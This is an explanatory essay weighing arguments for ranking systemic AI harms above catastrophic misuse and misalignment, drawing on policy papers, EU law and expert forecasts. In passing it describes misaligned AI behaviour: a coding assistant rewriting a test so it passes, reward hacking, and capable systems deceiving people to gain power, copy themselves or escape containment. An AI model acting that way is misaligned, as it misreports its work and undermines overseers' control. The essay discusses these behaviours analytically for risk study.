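# Ranking systemic AI harms above catastrophic misuse and misalignment

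## The ranking and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which risks should come first. Much of the public debate concerns sudden disasters, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or an AI system escaping human control. Other researchers rank slower, more diffuse harms above these, such as widening inequality, loss of trust and concentrated power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known statement of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, large-scale social harms "become far more important than the catastrophic ones".

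Electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in the essay's sense, even though both remade the societies that adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change economies and societies over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They contrast this view with the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far beyond human ability).

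They list several kinds of systemic harm. The economic harms are massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and rising inequality. The harms to information and trust are the erosion of social trust, a polluted supply of information and the decline of the free press. The political harms are concentration of power, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian rule. The remaining harms are entrenched bias and discrimination. They attribute all of these to people and organisations who use AI to advance their own interests. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan summarises the advice to policymakers as "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

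The claim is conditional, so a reader could accept that systemic harms would matter most in a world of normal AI but reject the ranking because they doubt that we live in such a world. The two men have also not repeated the claim in every later statement of their views. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation with four theses about AI and society, none of which places one class of harm above another. The theses do call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) is only one part.

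### Causes and severities

A systemic harm is large-scale damage to society that builds up from many uses of a technology and that nobody can trace to one system or event. Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which engineers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. Only growers with plenty of capital could afford the harvester, and it was so productive that the others could not compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The harvester did not malfunction and nobody used it with malice. AI could cause a similar harm if thousands of firms each gave a chatbot the routine work that trainees used to do. Ten years later, young people might have no way into the profession,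 though no single firm had done anything remarkable.

Catastrophic misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass casualties or comparable destruction. For example, someone with a grievance and a garage laboratory could get guidance from a chatbot on growing a pathogen, guidance that once took a team of specialists. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, point out that in such cases the AI may work exactly as designed. Cloning a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account is also misuse, but the harm is far too small to count as catastrophic. The boundary with systemic harm is blurry, since a government that buys a mass surveillance system also acts on purpose. The difference is roughly whether anyone is aiming at mass death or destruction.

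Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. An everyday example is a coding assistant that is asked to make a failing test pass and rewrites the test instead of repairing the program. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, traces misaligned behaviour to flaws that humans can introduce during design and development. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another is goal misgeneralisation, where it learns an aim that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. In the dangerous version, a capable system uses deception or manipulation to gain power or spread copies of itself. Only this version is weighed against systemic harm for first place in the ranking.

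Those three terms describe how harm comes about, while "catastrophe" and "existential catastrophe" describe how severe it is. A catastrophe kills very many people or does comparable damage, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, counting everyone affected and not only the dead, and add that humanity can eventually recover. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide totalitarian regime that no one could ever remove would also qualify.

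A harm's cause and its severity vary independently, which makes the ranking harder to state. Narayanan and Kapoor define systemic risks as falling below the catastrophic and existential level, so by their own definition they put the less severe class of harm first. Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, or AI surveillance that keeps hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control, as a catastrophe, and for them a systemic process could even end in an existential one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argues, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), that small connected disruptions could add up to an existential catastrophe. If systemic harms can be catastrophic, part of the disagreement disappears, because someone who works against entrenched power is also working against catastrophe.

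That merger needs an argument, though, not just a label. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or permanently disempower humanity, holds that concentrated power does not by itself amount to either outcome. According to the paper, anyone who claims that it leads to one of them has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This requirement seems fair, because without it almost any social problem could be treated as seriously as extinction just by being described as a first step towards it.

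### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a nearly identical phrase, "systemic risk", for something else. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps.

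Most of the dangers that regulators then look for are ones that Narayanan and Kapoor rank second. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions intentional misuse, problems of control and alignment, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for these models requires providers to assess four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. So when an EU official says that systemic risks must come first, the official may mean almost the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean.

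The two senses still overlap, because the Act's definition covers effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole. The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the result a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". Researchers also use the term broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists misalignment and rogue AI as systemic risks, alongside damage to democracy, discrimination and economic disruption. The ranking makes no sense under a definition that broad, because both sides of the comparison count as systemic. But a modest CV-screening program used by half the employers in a country could do systemic harm in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense without being a systemic risk under the Act, which deals with hiring tools in other provisions.

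### What a priority ranking ranks

Calling a risk "more important" can mean at least three things: that it is worse, that it is more urgent, or that it should get any additional money, legislation or attention. People switch between these meanings without noticing. An example with invented figures shows how much they can differ.

A town council is responsible for three hazards. The dam above the town would kill 2,000 people if it failed, but engineers inspect it and put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. A rotten footbridge may give way this week, and a £50 barrier would close it. A road crossing kills one person every five years. The dam is the worst of the three hazards and the footbridge is the most urgent. Suppose the council buys the barrier and has £100,000 left, enough to halve the danger at the dam or at the crossing, but not both. Spending the money on the dam would save one life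 a century on average, while spending it on traffic lights at the crossing would save ten. The council would be right to fix the crossing, even though the dam is the greater danger.

The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That improves on severity alone, but it leaves out how much of the danger the next pound spent would remove, as in the traffic lights example.

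Of these meanings, Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking is most naturally read as the one about where effort should go next, because their essay describes its recommendation as a shift in focus and its last part is about policy. They cannot mean worst-case severity, since they themselves put systemic risks below the catastrophic level. Urgency plays some part for their readers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, identifies their discussion of trying to prevent catastrophic harm at this early stage as most relevant to lawyers.

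On this reading, the ranking matters only where the two kinds of work compete, and often they may not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that harm stays limited even when dangerous AI is widely available. Narayanan's slides present a free press and equitable labour markets as protection against catastrophe too. A government can fund such measures without choosing between the two kinds of work, unless money is short or a measure against one danger worsens the other. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the second kind of conflict is real, because they expect drastic steps to control superintelligent AI to make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

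### Four possible grounds and a test

Someone who ranks systemic harms first could be relying on any of four grounds, or on a mixture of them.

The most obvious reason for the ranking is *probability*. Catastrophe may be so unlikely that, despite its enormous scale, it matters less than inequality and lost trust, which are close to certain.

*Tractability* is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would remove. A person might take catastrophe seriously and still think that nobody knows how to make it less likely, while governments already have labour law and competition policy to address systemic harms. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) lean towards this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many points at which to intervene.

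*Standards of evidence* concern what should count as a good enough reason to act. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 real incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. No such record could exist for human extinction, so the case for that risk has to rest on argument, experiment and analogy. Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, suspect that the ranking depends largely on standards of evidence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they accuse the essay of labelling some dangers "speculative risk" and then giving the whole category lower priority.

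*Values* determine whose losses count and how much. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to reasoning in which the probability of human extinction outweighs improvements to present lives, such as a new hospital. Someone could share that objection and still agree on every fact with people who reason this way.

It matters which reason supports the ranking, because Narayanan and Kapoor state that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They describe what they take to be the "median outcome", which is the middle of the range of possibilities and stays the same whether the chance of disaster is one in twenty or one in a million. The town's spending decision, however, depends on that chance. If the dam's yearly chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the same £100,000 would save a hundred lives a century at the dam and ten at the crossing, so the council should spend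 it on the dam.

The test for the ranking is therefore whether it can be defended if nobody will state a probability of catastrophe. An argument from probability alone fails this test because it needs at least an upper limit on that probability. An argument from tractability only partly avoids the problem, because the benefit of halving a danger depends on how large the danger was. Standards of evidence and values look more promising, since either might give a reason to put present harms first whatever the probability of catastrophe.

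## What the proponents' own writings give as reasons

Two years before *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan defended a weaker version of the ranking for different reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in a short essay that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent".

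In 2023, Narayanan and his co-authors called the other risks equally important. By 2025, he and Kapoor were calling systemic risks "far more important", provided that AI is a normal technology. Reading the texts closely shows which reasons the proponents give and how those reasons changed, but not whether they are sound.

### Urgency in the 2023 essay

Lazar and colleagues argue that if the signatories believe existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories do not believe this, runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict. Lazar and colleagues think most signatories do not believe it. They write that existing systems already do harm, are "sure to exacerbate inequality" and will help governments and companies restrict freedom. They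 add that "we can mitigate these risks now", without waiting for a scientific advance.

The authors rely on two of the four possible grounds. "A way off" and "sure to" express judgements of probability, and "we can mitigate these risks now" is a claim about tractability. They add that if a society neglects the harms it already has, there is little reason to trust it with future ones. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can also take on new ones, so their ranking is partly advice about what to do first.

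The proponents also distrust the industry leaders who signed. These leaders are the people best placed to gain wealth and power through AI, and the proponents think the regulation these leaders favour would strengthen their position. That is a good reason to examine the proposed regulation closely, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

The essay supports only part of the later ranking. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do anything a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier. They therefore rank deliberate misuse above misalignment, but their argument doesn't rank inequality above terrorists' use of chatbots.

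A technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study extinction risk soon published a reply, arguing mainly that inequality and concentrated power are categorically less important than extinction because societies can recover from them. This is an argument about severity, and the example of the dam and the road crossing shows why severity alone does not determine where to spend money. The technologist also assumed that societies can always undo entrenched power.

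The reply is stronger against the dilemma. A company can fear extinction and still keep working, because if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. A distant danger can also be urgent if the preparation takes long enough. Hinton was then predicting human-level AI within 20 years, and if making such a system safe also takes 20 years, the work has to start immediately. On motives, the reply cites Hinton's decision to give up a senior job at Google to speak out. These answers defeat the dilemma but leave the tractability claim mostly intact, because the reply includes little about how much any particular work would reduce the chance of extinction.

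### The 2025 essay's argument from causes

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the causes of systemic risks and much less from urgency. They say these risks come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, so AI need only amplify existing social instabilities. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. They consider such harms extremely serious but, unlike Kasirzadeh, think they are unlikely to become existential. They add that her account still relies largely on cyberattackers and similar threats, whereas their own concern is "the current path of capitalism".

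This is an argument from probability, though it contains no numbers. A harm that needs only existing motives and institutions is more likely than one that also needs a new kind of machine. Butterick makes this explicit when he writes that the slow corrosion of liberal democracy deserves more consideration because it needs neither malign actors nor a malfunction. The reasoning is sound, since each extra condition lowers the probability of an outcome. But it shows only which harm is more likely, and how much more likely also matters. A less likely harm can still justify precautions, as when householders insure against fire even though a leaking gutter is more likely.

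The ranking also depends in large part on the clause "if AI is normal technology". In a world where people stay in control of AI throughout, catastrophic misalignment is largely ruled out before anyone compares it with inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how likely such a world is, and describe their aim as stating a worldview "rather than defending a proposition". But they reject "fast takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, and conclude that they need not look beyond the world they describe. This amounts to treating the probability of other scenarios as low enough to ignore. A minister who thought the normal-technology view 70% likely to be right would still have to decide what to do about the 30% chance that it is wrong.

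The new argument also changed what the two men worked on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said they would write less about present-day and near-term impacts and more about the medium term. They have also rejected their earlier view that worrying about superintelligence distracts from immediate harms. Their ranking therefore now separates harms by cause rather than by how soon they occur, and some of the harms it puts first may be decades away.

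Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not include algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, in its list of systemic risks. The nearest entry is entrenched bias and discrimination, but monoculture can cause harm without increasing bias. If every employer in a city uses one screening program, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere, even if the program is no more biased than the recruiters it replaced. The concern comes from separate research. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed monoculture in hiring in 2021. Rishi Bommasani, who joined Kapoor and Narayanan in founding their new organisation in 2026, had earlier studied whether monoculture leads to the same people being turned away everywhere. In this work, they treat monoculture as a problem in its own right and do not weigh it against extinction.

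### Speculative risks and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They consider a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because an analyst's estimate of 10% mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and no observation made today would remove that uncertainty. They also hold that there are no comparable past events or precise models on which to base estimates of AI catastrophe.

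One argument for this ranking rests on standards of evidence. The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction between speculative and other risks does not hold up. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. Facts hidden today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change those estimates as decisively as research could change estimates about AI. The AI Futures Project also argues that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category were clear. In early March 2020, some observers extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and expected a pandemic. Others thought that outcome depended on too many unproven assumptions, but waiting for proof would have meant acting too late.

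The critics acknowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor never expressly recommend neglecting speculative risks. The asteroid example suggests the opposite, because astronomers responded to the uncertainty by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a central goal of policy. Taken at face value, their definition supports more research into misalignment and has little bearing on whether inequality matters more.

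In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations take years to adopt it. Attackers do not have to wait for that adoption, so on misuse they rely instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability (the offence-defence balance) and on society's ability to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan also set a higher burden of proof for government restrictions based on anticipated harm than for those based on demonstrated harm.

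That burden applies to restrictions, though, not to every effort against catastrophe. In the same essay they call for heavy investment in defences, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and security testing for hospitals and power grids. A reader could accept all of this and still favour spending more on preventing a biological attack than on reducing inequality. The two men's argument about misuse is mainly about which remedy to use.

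### Scarce time and money

Other proponents argue that governments and researchers cannot do everything at once. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues ask whether extra funding for AI's effects on labour is already less important than extra work on existential risk. This is the right question for ranking where effort should go next. The researchers, three at universities in Montréal and one at Google, think the labour funding is not less important, because they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely.

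Their reason is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligence could do without humanity only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Because an AI might manipulate people into doing this work for it, they recommend the kind of training and software that already protect against phishing. They do not object to continued research on existential risk from AI, but they deny that the risk should rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

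Proponents compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, on which the world spends relatively little because the probability is low. But astronomers can track asteroids and calculate their paths, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for a future AI system. The comparison therefore persuades only readers who already think the two probabilities are similarly small.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, also appeals to limited resources, but as a reason for delay. It recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks "for the time being", and accepts that they must eventually face existential risk. This recommendation rests on its view of AI progress in July 2025, when it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. By the end of 2026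 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so that premise no longer holds. The AI Futures Project would reject the delay in any case. It compares AI with antibiotic resistance, which would be a smaller problem today if doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics decades ago.

In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) adds a practical reason, complaining that science-fiction scenarios express fear without pointing to realistic changes in policy. He still thinks it plausible that AI systems will break out of their containers, says this is already happening, and considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from an AI with malignant intentions of its own.

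| Work | What it puts first | Main reasons | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar and colleagues | Existing and near-term harms, as more urgent | Runaway AI is some way off, and work on present harms can start now | Probability, tractability |
| Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Systemic harms, if AI is a normal technology | Existing interests are enough to cause them | Probability, standards of evidence |
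| Butterick | Corrosion of liberal democracy | It needs no malice or malfunction | Probability |
| Richards and colleagues | Documented harms | Extinction is extremely unlikely, and attention is limited | Probability, standards of evidence |
| Brookings | Urgent harms, for now | General AI is remote, and resources are limited | Probability |

All of these works rely on probability without giving a figure for the chance of catastrophe. None gives as its main reason that losses to people alive today should count for more than losses to future generations.

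### Critics who reject the comparison

Some critics of AI companies care about many of the same harms but do not hold the ranking, because they reject the terms used to state it. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote a well-known 2021 critique of language models with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal that needed one label for several unrelated projects. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and generate text. If she is right, "How likely is AI to cause extinction?" and "Is AI a normal technology?" are both badly formed questions, so her argument does not support Narayanan and Kapoor.

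Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, also reject a middle position that acknowledges the technology's harms but leaves room for responsible use. They criticize the systems themselves, the companies that build them and the governments those companies influence. Bender's point about the label is useful against imprecise language, but it does not remove the danger. A person who fears that a particular text-generating system could help someone make a pathogen can state that fear without using the term "AI".

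In her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) argued that calling AI normal places it in a story of inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests that shape technology. She is equally hostile to people who predict extinction, who in her view exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. Her criticism applies more to the word "normal" than to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because they explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future and also regard concentrated power as a central danger. Still, she wants people to be free to refuse the technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss how to adopt it safely.

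Pope Leo XIV comes closest to an argument from values. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared in May 2026, and he signed it 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. If treating people as data points is wrong, it is wrong however likely extinction is. That is a reason to oppose such treatment, but it takes a further argument to show that doing so should come before preventing a catastrophe.

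## Surveys and forecasts of AI risks

The proponents mostly argue that catastrophe is unlikely, but none of them gives a probability. Other researchers have asked hundreds of experts for one. Their surveys show what informed people believe and whether they would rank systemic harms first, but not whether those beliefs are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that governments should not act on estimates of the chance of extinction at all.

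### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, offers the most direct comparison of systemic and catastrophic risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

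The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on the top level thought there was a 20% chance that the risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

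| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

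The estimates that assume mitigations give some support for ranking systemic harms first. Even with mitigations, the experts gave power centralization an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the same for inequality and unemployment, compared with 9% for misalignment. The business-as-usual estimates count against that ranking, because dangerous capabilities and weapons come top. Neither argument is strong, because the differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the averages for both higher-ranked risks. The experts were just as divided when they chose the three risks that concerned them most, with about 27% including weapons and cyberattacks, 24% power centralization and 22% disinformation.

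The fall from one scenario to the other is a limited guide to tractability. Mitigations took about 10 points off dangerous capabilities and 7 off power centralization, but both fell by roughly 40% of their starting figures. The organisers warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. They also did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, so the survey cannot show where extra effort would do most good.

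A larger problem is the definition of catastrophe. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as worldwide democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in (a regime that becomes practically impossible to remove). Treating the first two as equal implies that a life is worth $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries usually assume. The organisers suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. One expert who gave power centralization 18% might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship, and another of a few companies overcharging their customers by $100 billion.

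The figures may also all be too high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and even with mitigations no risk fell below 5%. The 24 include exposure to toxic content, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It is hard to believe that toxic content has even a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. One possible explanation is that people who have to spread 100 points over five boxes tend to put a few in each. The organisers add that their experts specialise in AI risk, that some volunteered, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than trained forecasters do.

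### The 2022 tournament and its successors

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared forecasts by experts on particular threats with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The 169 participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

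The debate hardly changed anyone's mind, and when the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, they remained just as far apart. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

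Who took part also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritize existential risks.

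Small changes in wording had an even larger effect. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave members of the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer became 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Experts with settled views are probably less suggestible, but the tournament did not test them this way.

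By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, while experts had given 8.6%. Across all the checked questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with forecasters' views on long-term risk. The results so far therefore give no reason to favour either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

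The institute now runs a panel that surveys the same AI experts repeatedly. Narayanan co-authored the panel's first report (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), in which the great majority of forecasts fell far short of warnings from leaders of AI laboratories that superintelligence is imminent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's risk forecasts from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. The 2030 figures are far below those in the Delphi study, at least partly because the threshold here is about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or $100 billion.

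The same panel also forecast two systemic harms. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The panel expected the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress, or $46 billion with slow progress.

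These forecasts match the proponents' view on one point, that serious systemic harm is more likely than mass death. But the panel's question about democracies did not separate AI's contribution from other threats to them. The forecasts also do not establish how bad the loss of two democracies would be compared with 800 million deaths, and a ranking requires that comparison.

### What researchers and the public worry about

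Surveys of people's worries seem to support the ranking more than surveys of their probability estimates. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse in the sense of incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

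The full list of answers is less favourable. Only 3.8% of respondents named inequality and 3.9% named concentrated power, each close to the 4.0% who named alignment and control. The largest category, malicious use, ranges from petty crime to the conduct of armies, so it may include some fears of catastrophic misuse. The response rate was only 7.6%, and people who care about the social effects of AI may have been more willing to answer.

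Naming a main worry is also different from estimating a probability. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), half of the researchers put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. The two surveys are compatible because a researcher can believe that such an outcome is 5% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading.

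Each survey's wording may also have biased its answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many questions assumed what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. An open question about worries, by contrast, favours topics in the news.

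O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers a list of possible harms that the UK's statistics office had put to the public in 2023. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Among researchers, the figures were 77%, 65% and 59% respectively (Tech Brew, 2025). This suggests that concern about systemic harm extends well beyond a few academics. But people could choose as many harms as they liked, so the percentages do not show which one they would tackle first.

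Some experts may worry little about catastrophe because they have not studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

### The case against using extinction probabilities

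Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give these probabilities no weight. They accept that a well-founded estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make preventing it a top priority. But they say nobody has such an estimate, because there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and all of them fail for AI extinction risk.

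One way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event happened in similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

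Forecasters can also rely on a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can work out how rare one must be because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency changes with size. No comparable theory describes technological progress or the behaviour of governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a rare event. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred.

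G's mistakes barely affect the scores. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An event with a true chance of 0.5% usually does not happen, and F's penalty is then 0.000025 and G's is 0.0001. Luck on the other 99 events in every hundred affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an evaluator would need around a trillion forecasts from each person to be 95% sure that F would score better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the evaluator would still need around a hundred million.

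The figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects each one's score separately. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. That is still hundreds of times as many as the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right in practice that a forecaster could routinely assign a 1% probability to one-in-a-million events without anyone noticing.

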